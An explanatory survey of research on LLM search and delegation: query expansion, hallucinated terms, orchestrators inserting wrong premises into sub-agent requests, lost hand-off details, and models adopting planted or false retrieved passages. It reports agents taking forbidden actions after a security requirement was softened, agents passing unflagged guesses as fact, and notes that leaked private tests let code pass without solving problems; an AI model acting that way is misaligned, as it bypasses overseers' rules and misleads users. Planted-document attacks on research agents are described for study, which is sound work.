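A model that can write a passage resembling the right document may have learned the answer in training. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact verification, in which a system looks for evidence and judges whether a claim is true. The study used 10,922 claims from three benchmarks: FEVER, which takes its evidence from Wikipedia; SciFact, which uses scientific abstracts; and AVeriTeC, which uses web pages.

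Seven models wrote passages for these claims. Yoon and colleagues split each passage into sentences and removed any that only repeated the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the benchmark's correct evidence entailed each remaining sentence, meaning the sentence must be true if the evidence is. The researchers called a claim "matched" if its passage had at least one entailed sentence. The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6 to 83.5 percent, depending on the benchmark, model and method, with the highest shares on FEVER.

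The table shows recall, the percentage of the correct evidence that appeared in the top five results, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

| Benchmark and method | Plain search, all claims | Expanded, all claims | Expanded, matched claims | Expanded, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
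| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that query expansion helped consistently only when the generated passage contained something the evidence supported. They suspect knowledge leakage, meaning that the models had been trained on the benchmarks' sources and were reproducing them, though they do not claim to have traced any passage to training data. If they are right, the benchmarks would exaggerate how well expansion works on obscure or new subjects.

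The figures for plain search cover all claims together, so they don't show how much expansion helped matched and unmatched claims separately. Unmatched claims may be harder to find evidence for by any method. With Query2doc on FEVER, 75.8 percent of claims matched, and expansion scored 23.8 on the rest. The published figures are consistent with plain search also scoring 23.8 on the unmatched claims, in which case expansion did nothing for them and added about 7 points for matched ones. They are also consistent with plain search scoring only 15 on the unmatched claims, in which case expansion added almost 9 points for them and about 4 for matched ones.

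Matching the evidence is also a poor guide to whether a passage is true. A passage about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg matched the evidence on two of her cancers and correctly added a third, lung cancer in 2018, which the evidence didn't mention. An unmatched passage agreed with a claim that deaths in the United States in 2020 were much the same as in the previous five years, and cited unspecified "recent data". Deaths had risen sharply. A search based on that passage would favour documents that repeat the mistake.

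*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) avoided the gap by measuring plain search separately for familiar and unfamiliar queries. A query counted as unfamiliar if the model that wrote the expansions answered it incorrectly when asked directly. The table shows how much Query2doc, with Llama 3 8B writing the passages, changed the nDCG@10 score. BM25 is the keyword search, and Contriever searches by embedding.

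| Test set | BM25, unfamiliar | BM25, familiar | Contriever, unfamiliar | Contriever, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +7.4 | +9.4 | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA | +3.2 | +3.9 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | +1.6 | +1.1 | −10.0 | −1.9 |

Query expansion improved results for unfamiliar queries on three of the four sets with keyword search, but made them worse on all four with Contriever. "Fails" is therefore too strong a word for keyword search. Models also have little information about events after their knowledge cutoff, so expansion may be least reliable for news.

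Abe and colleagues trace much of the harm to names. When a question asks what or who, the invented passage usually contains proper nouns, which search engines weight heavily. If the model had named the wrong singer for *Monk*, the search would have favored passages about that singer. In the MS MARCO keyword searches, expansion still helped with unfamiliar "how" questions, which seldom depend on a name. A method that paraphrased the query without trying to answer it never made keyword results worse for either kind of question.

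Query expansion also worked badly on ambiguous queries. On AmbigDocs, a test set of questions about names that several people, places or things share, Query2doc reduced Contriever's recall in the first 100 results by 25.5 points for questions with at least four possible meanings and by 17 points for those with two or three. Expansion worked best for popular meanings, as ranked by Wikipedia page views. Someone searching for the less famous of two namesakes may therefore get worse results because of intent drift, even if everything in the generated passage is true of the famous one.

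### Filtering out invented content

GOLFer, a system described by Liu and Zhang (2025), in *GOLFer*, tries to remove invented sentences before the search. Llama 3 8B writes five passages for each query, and the system gives every sentence two scores. One measures how unsure the model was when it wrote the sentence. For each token, the system calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model gave to each possible token v. H is low when the model strongly favoured one token and high when it spread the probability across many. The score gives more weight to tokens that the model attended to more when generating the rest of the text. The other score comes from a separate model that estimates how far the other four passages contradict the sentence. GOLFer multiplies the two scores and deletes the sentence if the result exceeds 0.8.

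Liu and Zhang do not report what share of sentences this removes. GOLFer also has a component that gives the original query more weight, and they tested the two parts separately with an embedding-based search engine:

| Version | nDCG@10, TREC DL19 | nDCG@10, TREC DL20 |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Filter only | 68.6 | 64.6 |
| Reweighting only | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| Both | 73.0 | 72.2 |

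Most of the gain came from giving more weight to the user's words. The filter added less than a point, on tests with only 43 and 54 queries. It also misses errors that the model repeats in all five passages, such as the claim that *Monk* always had the same theme song.

SAFE-QE, from Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, is designed to catch some of these repeated errors. It works on individual terms and scores each one as follows:

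s = g − λr(1 − g) + μf

The system first searches with the plain query, and g measures how well the top documents support the term. To find r, the system randomly drops and recombines parts of the query and counts how often the model still produces the term. The value f is the share of ordinary attempts that include the term, and λ and μ are adjustable weights. A term's score drops most when the model produces it regardless of the query and no document supports it. The system then picks a small set of supported terms that together cover as many of the top documents as possible.

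Jaiswal and colleagues counted an added term as unsupported if no document that human assessors had judged relevant supported it. About 66 percent of the terms Query2doc added were unsupported (28 per query), as were about 66 percent of those HyDE added (57 per query). For SAFE-QE, the share was 46.5 percent, or between four and five terms per query. The number per query was lower mainly because SAFE-QE added far fewer terms.

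These percentages measure how often terms lack support in the relevant documents, not how often they are wrong. In keyword search, 3 percent of Query2doc's terms were unsupported on the TREC-COVID test set and 67 percent on SciFact. TREC-COVID lists hundreds of relevant documents for a typical query and SciFact usually only one, so a correct term is much more likely to be supported in TREC-COVID. The "2002" in the *Monk* passage would also count as supported if the year appeared in a relevant document for some other reason.

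Filtering out unsupported terms with SAFE-QE did not improve search results. Across four test sets, SAFE-QE averaged 0.404 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.411 for Query2doc and 0.410 for no expansion. It also took about 11 seconds per query, against 4 for Query2doc. The filtering is hard to justify for search alone, but it would matter more in a system that also shows the added text to the answering model.

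### Questions suggested by the search engine

A search engine can also suggest questions to the user. Google's "People Also Ask" box lists questions related to a search, and clicking on one reveals an answer and more questions. If a user clicks on a suggested question that contains a false premise, or pastes it into a chatbot, anyone who later reads the search record or the conversation will think the premise came from the user.

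Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, collected such questions by searching for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States. For each of 202 searches, their program clicked a random question, then a random one from those that appeared, continuing for up to ten steps. It did this twice per search and gathered 4,012 different questions.

GPT-5 classified 646 of the questions (16.1 percent) as containing a false assumption, such as "Why is metformin banned in the US?" Metformin, a widely used diabetes drug, is not banned there. Another 302 questions (7.5 percent) suggested a dangerous intention, such as taking a dog's medicine.

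The 16.1 percent figure depends on a broad definition of a false assumption. "What is the best medication for anxiety?" counts as containing one because no single drug is best for everyone, but it would mislead few people in the way the metformin question might. In a check of about 60 questions, GPT-5's labels agreed with human labels only 75 percent of the time. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged one in ten sound questions, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 646 questions it flagged.

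Questions with false assumptions tended to follow one another. After a question with a false assumption, 23.5 percent of the next questions also had one, compared with 14.9 percent after other questions. For dangerous intentions, the figures were 20.6 and 6.6 percent. The more false assumptions a chain already contained, the more likely the next question was to have one.

Xiong and colleagues describe this as errors propagating along the chain, but differences between the drugs may explain part of the pattern. If people have more misconceptions about gabapentin than about ibuprofen, the gabapentin chains will contain more false questions throughout, even if one false question doesn't make the next more likely. Comparing chains for the same drug would help separate the two explanations. The clicks were also random, whereas real users might avoid the strangest questions or be drawn to them.

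The answering model can still catch the error. When the researchers put 359 questions with more clearly false assumptions to ten models, GPT-5 dealt properly with the false assumption in 91 percent of cases and Llama 3 8B in 47 percent. GPT-5 also judged the answers, which may have raised its own score.

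## Orchestrators that add wrong details to delegated tasks

An orchestrator writes a new request for each part of a task it hands to an executor. Like a prompt rewriter, it can put a guess into that request, and the executor can't check the guess against the user's words because it never receives them. Stojanovska and colleagues counted the details that orchestrators added to requests about books and checked whether they were right. When GPT-5 added what kind of work a title referred to, it was nearly always right about books it could have learned about in training, but nearly always wrong about newer ones.

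### The same questions with and without delegation

The researchers wrote requests about the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' economic growth and the launch years of products. Most requests covered four or five items, so they were easy to split up. Some requests were about facts from 2014 to 2021, before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and others about facts from 2025 and 2026, after the cutoffs.

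Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B each answered the requests in four set-ups. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, a single agent could search the web and open pages. In the third, forced delegation, an orchestrator with no web access had to send every item to an executor that could search. In the fourth, optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer an item itself if it knew the answer, and it did so for 21 percent of items. Each executor was a fresh copy of the orchestrator's model, and the orchestrator saw only the executor's final answer. The table gives the average share of items the models got right.

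| Set-up | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, forced delegation did no worse than a single agent on older facts and 9 percentage points worse on newer ones. It did worse in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10. The effect varied a lot between models, and Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight combinations.

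### Right about old books, wrong about new ones

To find the added details, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the user's question with the first request an executor received about each book and listed any words that narrowed or changed which work the request meant. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 specified the medium, such as "novel", in up to 98 percent of its requests about older books. The medium was right 93 percent of the time for older books and 6 percent for new ones.

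The other models' guesses also became much less reliable after the cutoff. The table shows how often an added medium was correct under forced delegation and how accurate the final answers about new books were.

| Model | Medium right, old books (%) | Medium right, new books (%) | Accuracy on new books, single agent | Accuracy on new books, forced delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
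| GPT-5 | 93 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 21 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69 | 22 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

These percentages cover only the requests in which the model added a medium, and some models added one much less often than GPT-5. Claude's 0 percent could come from only a few requests, which would explain why the quality of its answers dropped so little. Orchestrators also added authors' names. GPT-5 got 95 percent of these right for older books and none right for new ones, although it named authors for new books much less often. It apparently tended to leave out authors it couldn't identify, but it still guessed the medium.

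One new title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the user's question. Another was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. GPT-5 asked about "the most notable film or short film" with exactly that title. The executor found the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on as the answer.

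The Lord Huron mistake was a case of intent drift, which only someone who knew what the user wanted could have noticed. The song exists, so the request about it contained nothing false. The request about *The Calamity Club* presupposed a film, and the search results gave the executor good reason to doubt that there was one. The executor could have replied that it had found only a novel.

The orchestrator's instructions may have encouraged such guesses. They required it to make each part of the task "self-contained", and a title alone hardly identifies a work. GPT-5 seems to have guessed from an unfamiliar title, much as survey respondents guessed the purpose of the Monetary Control Act from its name.

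GPT-5 did much better with the same titles when it worked as a single agent. When its first search for a new book included a medium, the medium was right 63 percent of the time. It added details to searches less often than to delegated requests, so it may have added them mainly when it had better grounds. A single agent also works through the whole list in one context, so once it has found that the first title is a novel, it can reasonably guess that the next one is too.

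### Did GPT-5 contradict the user?

Changing a book into a song would plainly fail to follow the request if the user had asked about books. The paper's introduction illustrates the task with a request about "the following books", but when Stojanovska and colleagues explain their scoring, they quote the wording as "Determine the release year for each of the following", followed by a list of titles.

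The appendix doesn't include a complete request, but the instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that the shorter wording was used. The model was supposed to count only information that was missing from the user's question. "Book" was a common addition, and it would not have counted if the question had mentioned books.

GPT-5 was therefore almost certainly filling in a missing detail rather than overriding the user. The phrase "release year" may have misled it, because people usually talk about the release of a film or song and the publication of a book. A librarian given only the words "The Night We Met" and "release year" might well have looked up the song.

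This makes the 6 percent figure a poor guide to delegation in general, because many real users would say they meant books, and the orchestrator could repeat that. The figure is better evidence of what happens when a request omits something important and the orchestrator doesn't recognise the names in it. In that situation GPT-5 could have asked about "the work titled 'The Calamity Club', of unknown type", but it usually picked a type.

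### An upper limit on reliance

Stojanovska and colleagues didn't report how often a wrong detail led to a wrong answer. Their other figures set an upper limit on it, however, through a calculation that is not in the paper. Let a, e and r be GPT-5's addition, error and reliance rates for the medium of new books. The share of new books that went wrong through an added medium is the product of the three, which can't be larger than the share that went wrong for any reason:

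a × e × r ≤ 1 − accuracy

GPT-5's accuracy on new books under forced delegation was 0.60, so 40 percent of its answers were wrong. The error rate e was 0.94. If GPT-5 added a medium to new books as often as it did to older ones, at most 98 percent of the time, then:

r ≤ 0.40 / (0.98 × 0.94) ≈ 0.43

On that assumption, at most 43 percent of the wrong additions led to a wrong answer. This limit depends heavily on a. If GPT-5 added a medium to only 70 percent of new books, the limit rises to 61 percent, and if it did so for fewer than about 43 percent, the figures set no limit. The sample was also small, with 100 new books in 20 requests. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.46 to 0.72, so the limit could be anywhere from 30 to 59 percent when a is 0.98.

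The true rate is probably below the limit, because some of the wrong answers must have had other causes. GPT-5 got 9 percent of the same books wrong when it worked as a single agent. If it would have made those errors under delegation even without wrong additions, the additions account for at most 31 percentage points of the error rate, and the estimate falls to 34 percent. This comparison is rough, because the single agent may also have made some of its errors by searching for the wrong medium.

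Executors often found the right year for a book even when the request described it as a song or film. This may be partly because GPT-5.6 Luna, which counted the additions, was told to include guesses and lists of options, such as "song or album". An executor might treat such a list as a hint, but treat "the song by Lord Huron" as an instruction. The count also covers only the first request about each book. GPT-5 often delegated the same item again, and a later request may have corrected the mistake.

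In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) directly measured much smaller models' reliance on a parent agent's conclusions. They gave sub-agents tasks such as adding up many items, along with an outdated conclusion from the parent agent and all the data needed to work out the right answer. When the outdated conclusion was the only one they received, four Qwen3 models adopted it between 69 and 97 percent of the time.

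A correct, current note from the parent greatly helped the two biggest of those models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given both notes, they followed the outdated one at most 3 percent of the time, even when it appeared 32 times. The model with 1.7 billion parameters still followed it about half the time. The bigger models were evidently good at choosing between the two notes but weren't checking the conclusion against the data, since they had the same data when they got it wrong without the correct note. A delegated request normally contains only one version of the task, so an executor has no second note to compare it with unless its searches find one.

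### Failures with other causes

Added details can't account for all of the harm from delegation. GPT-5's accuracy fell most on questions about economic growth in 2025, from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation. Each of these questions is about one country's growth in one year, so there is no medium for the orchestrator to get wrong.

Lost error messages are a more likely cause there. In one case, the orchestrator told an executor to get a figure from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access to the page. The executor didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Across all four subjects, single agents got 73 percent of items right when a website blocked access to a page, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation. Some of that gap may reflect harder items, since the affected items were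 not the same in each set-up.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested whether telling executors to report pages they couldn't open would help. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89, while gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Either the missing reports were only part of the problem, or the orchestrators used the new reports poorly.

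Orchestrators also sometimes rejected correct answers, though they challenged only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of them. When an executor reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the gpt-oss-120b orchestrator put the year at 2022 and generated "Subagent is wrong". Orchestrators much more often sent the same question out again after a correct answer, doing so 6.4 percent of the time for older facts and 8.8 percent for newer ones.

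The researchers didn't try telling orchestrators to leave out assumptions, because correct ones can help. For example, adding the author Kristen Ashley to a request about *Sebring* helped an executor find the right book. An orchestrator could keep that benefit by sending the user's exact words along with its own guess, marked as a guess. The executor could then compare the guess with the user's words, but whether it would do so is an open question.

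### Details that go missing

An orchestrator can also leave out something the sub-agent needs. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build AI agents for simulated businesses. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and then wrote instructions for a sub-agent that did the coding. The orchestrator had the name of the field in which documents would arrive, "file_data", but the sub-agent could get it only from those instructions.

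In one build, an agent was supposed to check contracts for violations of company policy. The orchestrator left out the name of the input field that held the text, telling the sub-agent only that it would be in "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed plausible but wrong names, so its code looked for fields named "content", "data" and "b64", and the finished agent never read a contract.

The field name went missing in this way in 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent). Only three of the seven tasks involved attachments, and in those the rate was 23 percent. In the contract task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Srivastava and colleagues searched for the literal name and counted a loss only if no instruction contained it, so they treat their figure as a minimum. The figure also covers only one easily checked detail of the many an orchestrator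 could drop.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the name in 4 of 18 builds. In their makers' own coding tools, where one agent both read the specification and wrote the code, the same models never failed to read an attachment. This is good evidence that the hand-off caused the losses, although the tools also differed in other ways.

A hand-off note can also mention a requirement but wrongly present it as optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to send a document summary outside the company before a deadline. A reviewing model notes that security approval is missing, so nobody may send the summary yet. The hand-off note still mentions the approval, but it omits the rule that the summary can't be sent without it and falsely describes it as a formality that shouldn't affect the deadline. The next agent then asks to send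 the summary.

They ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. When the hand-off stated the reviewer's finding directly, no requirement lost its force and no agent chose a forbidden action. When the hand-off left the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with, the requirement lost its force in 76.7 percent of cases, and agents chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent. After several rounds of summarising, the requirement lost its force in 97.2 percent of cases, but agents chose a forbidden action in only 31.9 percent. Checking only the agents' actions would therefore miss many damaged hand-offs.

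These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers designed the hand-offs to put the requirement at risk, used only artificial tasks, and told the receiving agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop because of mere caveats. The repairs are more informative because they started from the same 64 hand-offs. Unrepaired, these hand-offs led to forbidden actions 85.2 percent of the time. Restoring the full requirement reduced this to zero. Telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6 percent, but left the note wrong for anyone who used it later.

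Additions and losses need different checks. A reader can spot "song" as an addition by comparing the delegated request with the user's question, even without knowing whether it is right. To find a loss, the reader must know everything the orchestrator knew and which parts of it the executor needed. The executor can also catch an addition more easily, because a search may turn up evidence against a wrong claim, while an agent that doesn't know about a rule has little reason to look for it.

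Information losses can build up when agents summarise one another's summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models play 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The chain of eight agents lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history, depending on the model.

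The length limit was not the main problem, since the games' designer had fitted each full set of rules into 300 characters. When Liu kept the limit but let each writer see the record of every earlier round, notes recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games with the largest losses. In one game, the notes in the ordinary chain had accumulated guesses about why earlier rounds had ended, while the writers with the full record found the actual rule. Later agents in the ordinary chain could not check those guesses because they did not have the evidence behind them.

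### Results on newer models

The four models in *Lost in Delegation* all date from 2025. Later models also have knowledge cutoffs, so users will still ask them about books and products they don't know. Newer models might guess less, or their executors might notice a mismatch sooner, but only counting the additions again would show whether they do.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gives an example involving two newer models, MiniMax-M2.7 and MiniMax-M3, in which only M2.7 added a premise. A company's logs go to a server cluster called EU2 because the provider has closed the older EU1 to new data. EU2 then loses some of the logs, and an engineer asks an agent to fix this through a sub-agent. M2.7 didn't read the record of the closure. It assumed without support that EU1 "must still be accepting writes" and told its sub-agent to switch the logs to that cluster, without mentioning that this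 was a guess. M3 read the record and passed it on to its sub-agent.

Some newer models are very good at keeping details. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never dropped the field name in their 18 *AppSci-Bench* builds with attachments, while gpt-oss-120b, which *Lost in Delegation* also tested, dropped it in 8. But all six of Liu's models, including gpt-6.1-sol, learned less in the chain than alone. More capable models coped with games that weaker ones could not, but they still lost information in games at the limit of their ability.

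Deciding what each sub-agent needs is also still hard. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on sorting pieces of information among sub-agents and writing the sub-agents' prompts. To pass, a model had to give every sub-agent exactly the pieces it needed. GPT-5.5 passed 62 percent of the time, Claude Fable 5 about 31 percent, and the average model 17 percent. Models left shared background out of 12 to 45 percent of the roles that needed it, depending on the type of role and team. In the sorting task, they also gave sub-agents information meant for others, on average more than twice per scenario. This extra information was seldom false but could still do harm. For instance, a coding agent that receives a reviewer's private tests can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem.

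That benchmark examined only the prompts, not what sub-agents did with them. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared finished work on 166 office tasks with and without sub-agents. Delegation improved the results of most of the open models tested, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with it and cost more to run. Ding and colleagues traced some of the wasted cost to unnecessary or unverified delegation. They did not count added premises, so it is unclear whether wrong guesses in the delegated requests contributed.

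## Retrieved passages that bring in false or mismatched claims

An executor's web searches can correct an orchestrator's wrong guess, but they can also introduce new errors, sometimes because a retrieved passage is false. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched Google for "When did season 5 of prison break come out?" One result gave May 30, 2017, the date of the last episode, but the season had started on April 4.

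A passage can also be true but answer a different question. The University of Hong Kong appointed 123 new academic staff in 2024 and 108 in 2023. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked a search agent for the 2024 figure, it found a page about 2023 and answered 108 (*Lazy Grounding*, 2026).

Software that condenses passages can add a claim that none of them contains. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's short extracts for "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, because the source articles were about different events. If a summariser turned the 1933 extract into "Toyota was founded in 1933", it would add a mistake, because 1933 is when a loom manufacturer opened the car division that became a separate company in 1937.

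### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

Researchers often measure a model's reliance on false passages by altering a correct passage and checking whether the model follows the altered version or what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. It multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from slightly different to comical.

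One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the reference work gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage and 30 mg with the correct one. It answered 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. Models were generally less likely to adopt the false answer when the alteration was larger.

When a model's own answer was right, Claude Opus adopted the passage's wrong answer 31 percent of the time, GPT-4o 61 percent and GPT-3.5 63 percent. For every 10-point rise in the probability that a model gave its own answer, adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject and model. Ignoring passages would still be a poor policy, because the six models used the passage's answer 79 to 90 percent of the time when only the passage was right.

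These models are now old, but newer ones also adopt false passages. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote a true and a false news-style passage for each of 3,629 questions about events. Their ordinary prompt said the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer for events before their knowledge cutoffs. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly without a passage. The "warned" columns are for a stronger prompt, which said the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge.

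| Model | Known, ordinary prompt (%) | Known, warned (%) | Unknown, ordinary prompt (%) | Unknown, warned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 13.8 | 53.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 12.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 29.8 | 91.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 47.8 | 92.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 53.5 | 94.0 | 84.5 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models adopted false claims about events after the cutoff 72 to 94 percent of the time. This is understandable, since they could answer at most a tenth of these questions on their own and usually had nothing to compare the passage with. False passages are therefore most dangerous on recent events, which are a main reason for searching.

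The stronger warning barely changed how well models used true passages about the older events. Another safeguard did much worse. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to treat it as the main basis for their answer. A well-written false passage can easily pass a check for relevance and consistency, and adoption of false passages about the older events rose from 43 to 75 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 34 to 87 percent for o4-mini. For example, o4-mini could correctly name Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's December 2020 pick for health secretary, but with this prompt it accepted a passage naming Julian Castro.

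The same prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because the model declined to answer.

Instructions had an even larger effect in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, in front of each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98 to 99 percent of the time, even though they could answer roughly half the questions correctly without it. On a smaller set of questions, he told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. These three gave the false answer only 6 to 12 percent of the time with that instruction.

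The 98 to 99 percent figures probably overstate reliance on search results. The prompt didn't include the sentence's source, so a model could reasonably treat it as an assumption the user wanted it to make. In another version, the models first gave their own answers and were then shown the sentence as a new source that disagreed. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 95 percent of the time for the most obscure subjects and 71 percent for the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude's figures were almost the same, while Gemini switched about 95 percent of the time for both groups.

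### Whether the user hears about the conflict

A model that adopts a false claim can still tell the user that the claim contradicts what it learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* with five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. They used 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, then gave the models documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the document's answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

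Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models in the study mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so users could miss a conflict mentioned only there.

Luo and colleagues also gave models more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. The five tested models rated plausibility themselves, so an expert might have ranked the documents differently. Still, the result fits the olanzapine example and Sieker and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o accepted invented speeches more readily than invented karaoke.

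A real search returns several passages, and true ones may offset a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o's adoption rate fell from 58 to 38 percent. But a single false document can still mislead a research agent that reads other documents too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), agents never reached a particular false conclusion unless the researchers planted a document supporting it. With one such document, they reached it 54.7 percent of the time on average. Planting five raised the rate only to 58.3 percent.

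### True passages that answer another question

Zhang and colleagues tested whether true passages could mislead search agents. They had a model change one detail in each of a set of existing test questions, such as a year or a family relationship, so that the correct answer changed. In a separate step, the same model checked that each new question was clear and that the original answer no longer fitted it. They then added pages answering the changed questions to the agents' search results and asked the agents the original questions.

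Three agents answered four sets of 100 questions, with each question run three times. Depending on the agent and question set, they gave the answer to the wrong question in 5 to 36 percent of runs, averaging about 19 percent. Accuracy fell by only 5.9 points on average, partly because the agents would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway.

Agents that were about equally accurate without the added pages could respond to those pages very differently. On one set, adding the pages lowered the accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch by 17.3 points and that of an agent using Gemini 3 Flash by 3.3 points. In a sample of 100 runs per agent on that set, Tongyi opened at least one added page in 74 runs and the Gemini agent did so in two.

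True passages about a related question can also help. With such passages, Gemini's accuracy on another set of questions rose from 43.0 to 52.3 percent. One of those questions asked for the main character of an old video game. Gemini had previously got the game wrong, but the added pages named it, and Gemini then correctly answered Winky.

Some of the added claims may have been false, because people who checked 40 of the changed questions confirmed the new answer to 34. An agent that gave any of the 40 new answers was still wrong, since none was correct for the original question.

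Everything on the page about Hong Kong's 2023 appointments is true, so fact-checking it would find no errors. Catching the mismatch requires comparing the page with the question. Zhang and colleagues told the agent using GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's constraints in mind and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supported. That reduced its rate of answering the wrong question from 20.7 to 14.3 percent on one set.

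Outdated pages cause a similar mismatch even though nobody planted them. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna on August 8, 2026, whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. The article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

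Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. Across seven model set-ups using the same stored search results, 6.4 percent of answers were out of date when the model read only the search engine's extracts, compared with 1.3 percent when it opened and cited a page. Models might skip opening pages on different kinds of questions, which could explain some of the gap. But for 50 claims about sport, the researchers also put the right page into the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt.

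### Summaries that already contain the answer

Some systems have a large model condense the retrieved passages before a smaller model answers from the summary. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, using questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. When the summary contained the correct answer, the small model Qwen2.5 7B scored 54 on one test set, compared with 24 when it read the original passages, and 62 on the other, compared with 18.

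To find out why, the researchers replaced the correct answer in each summary with a placeholder. As a control, they replaced a random phrase of the same length instead. In all 12 combinations of models and tests, removing the answer lowered the score by 28 to 64 points more than removing the random phrase did.

About 80 percent of summaries contained the correct answer. On one test set, that share fell from 79 to 50 percent when a summariser didn't see the question, so the summariser was doing much of the answering. Condensing still helped, because the original passages usually contained the answer too, but the small model often failed to find it there.

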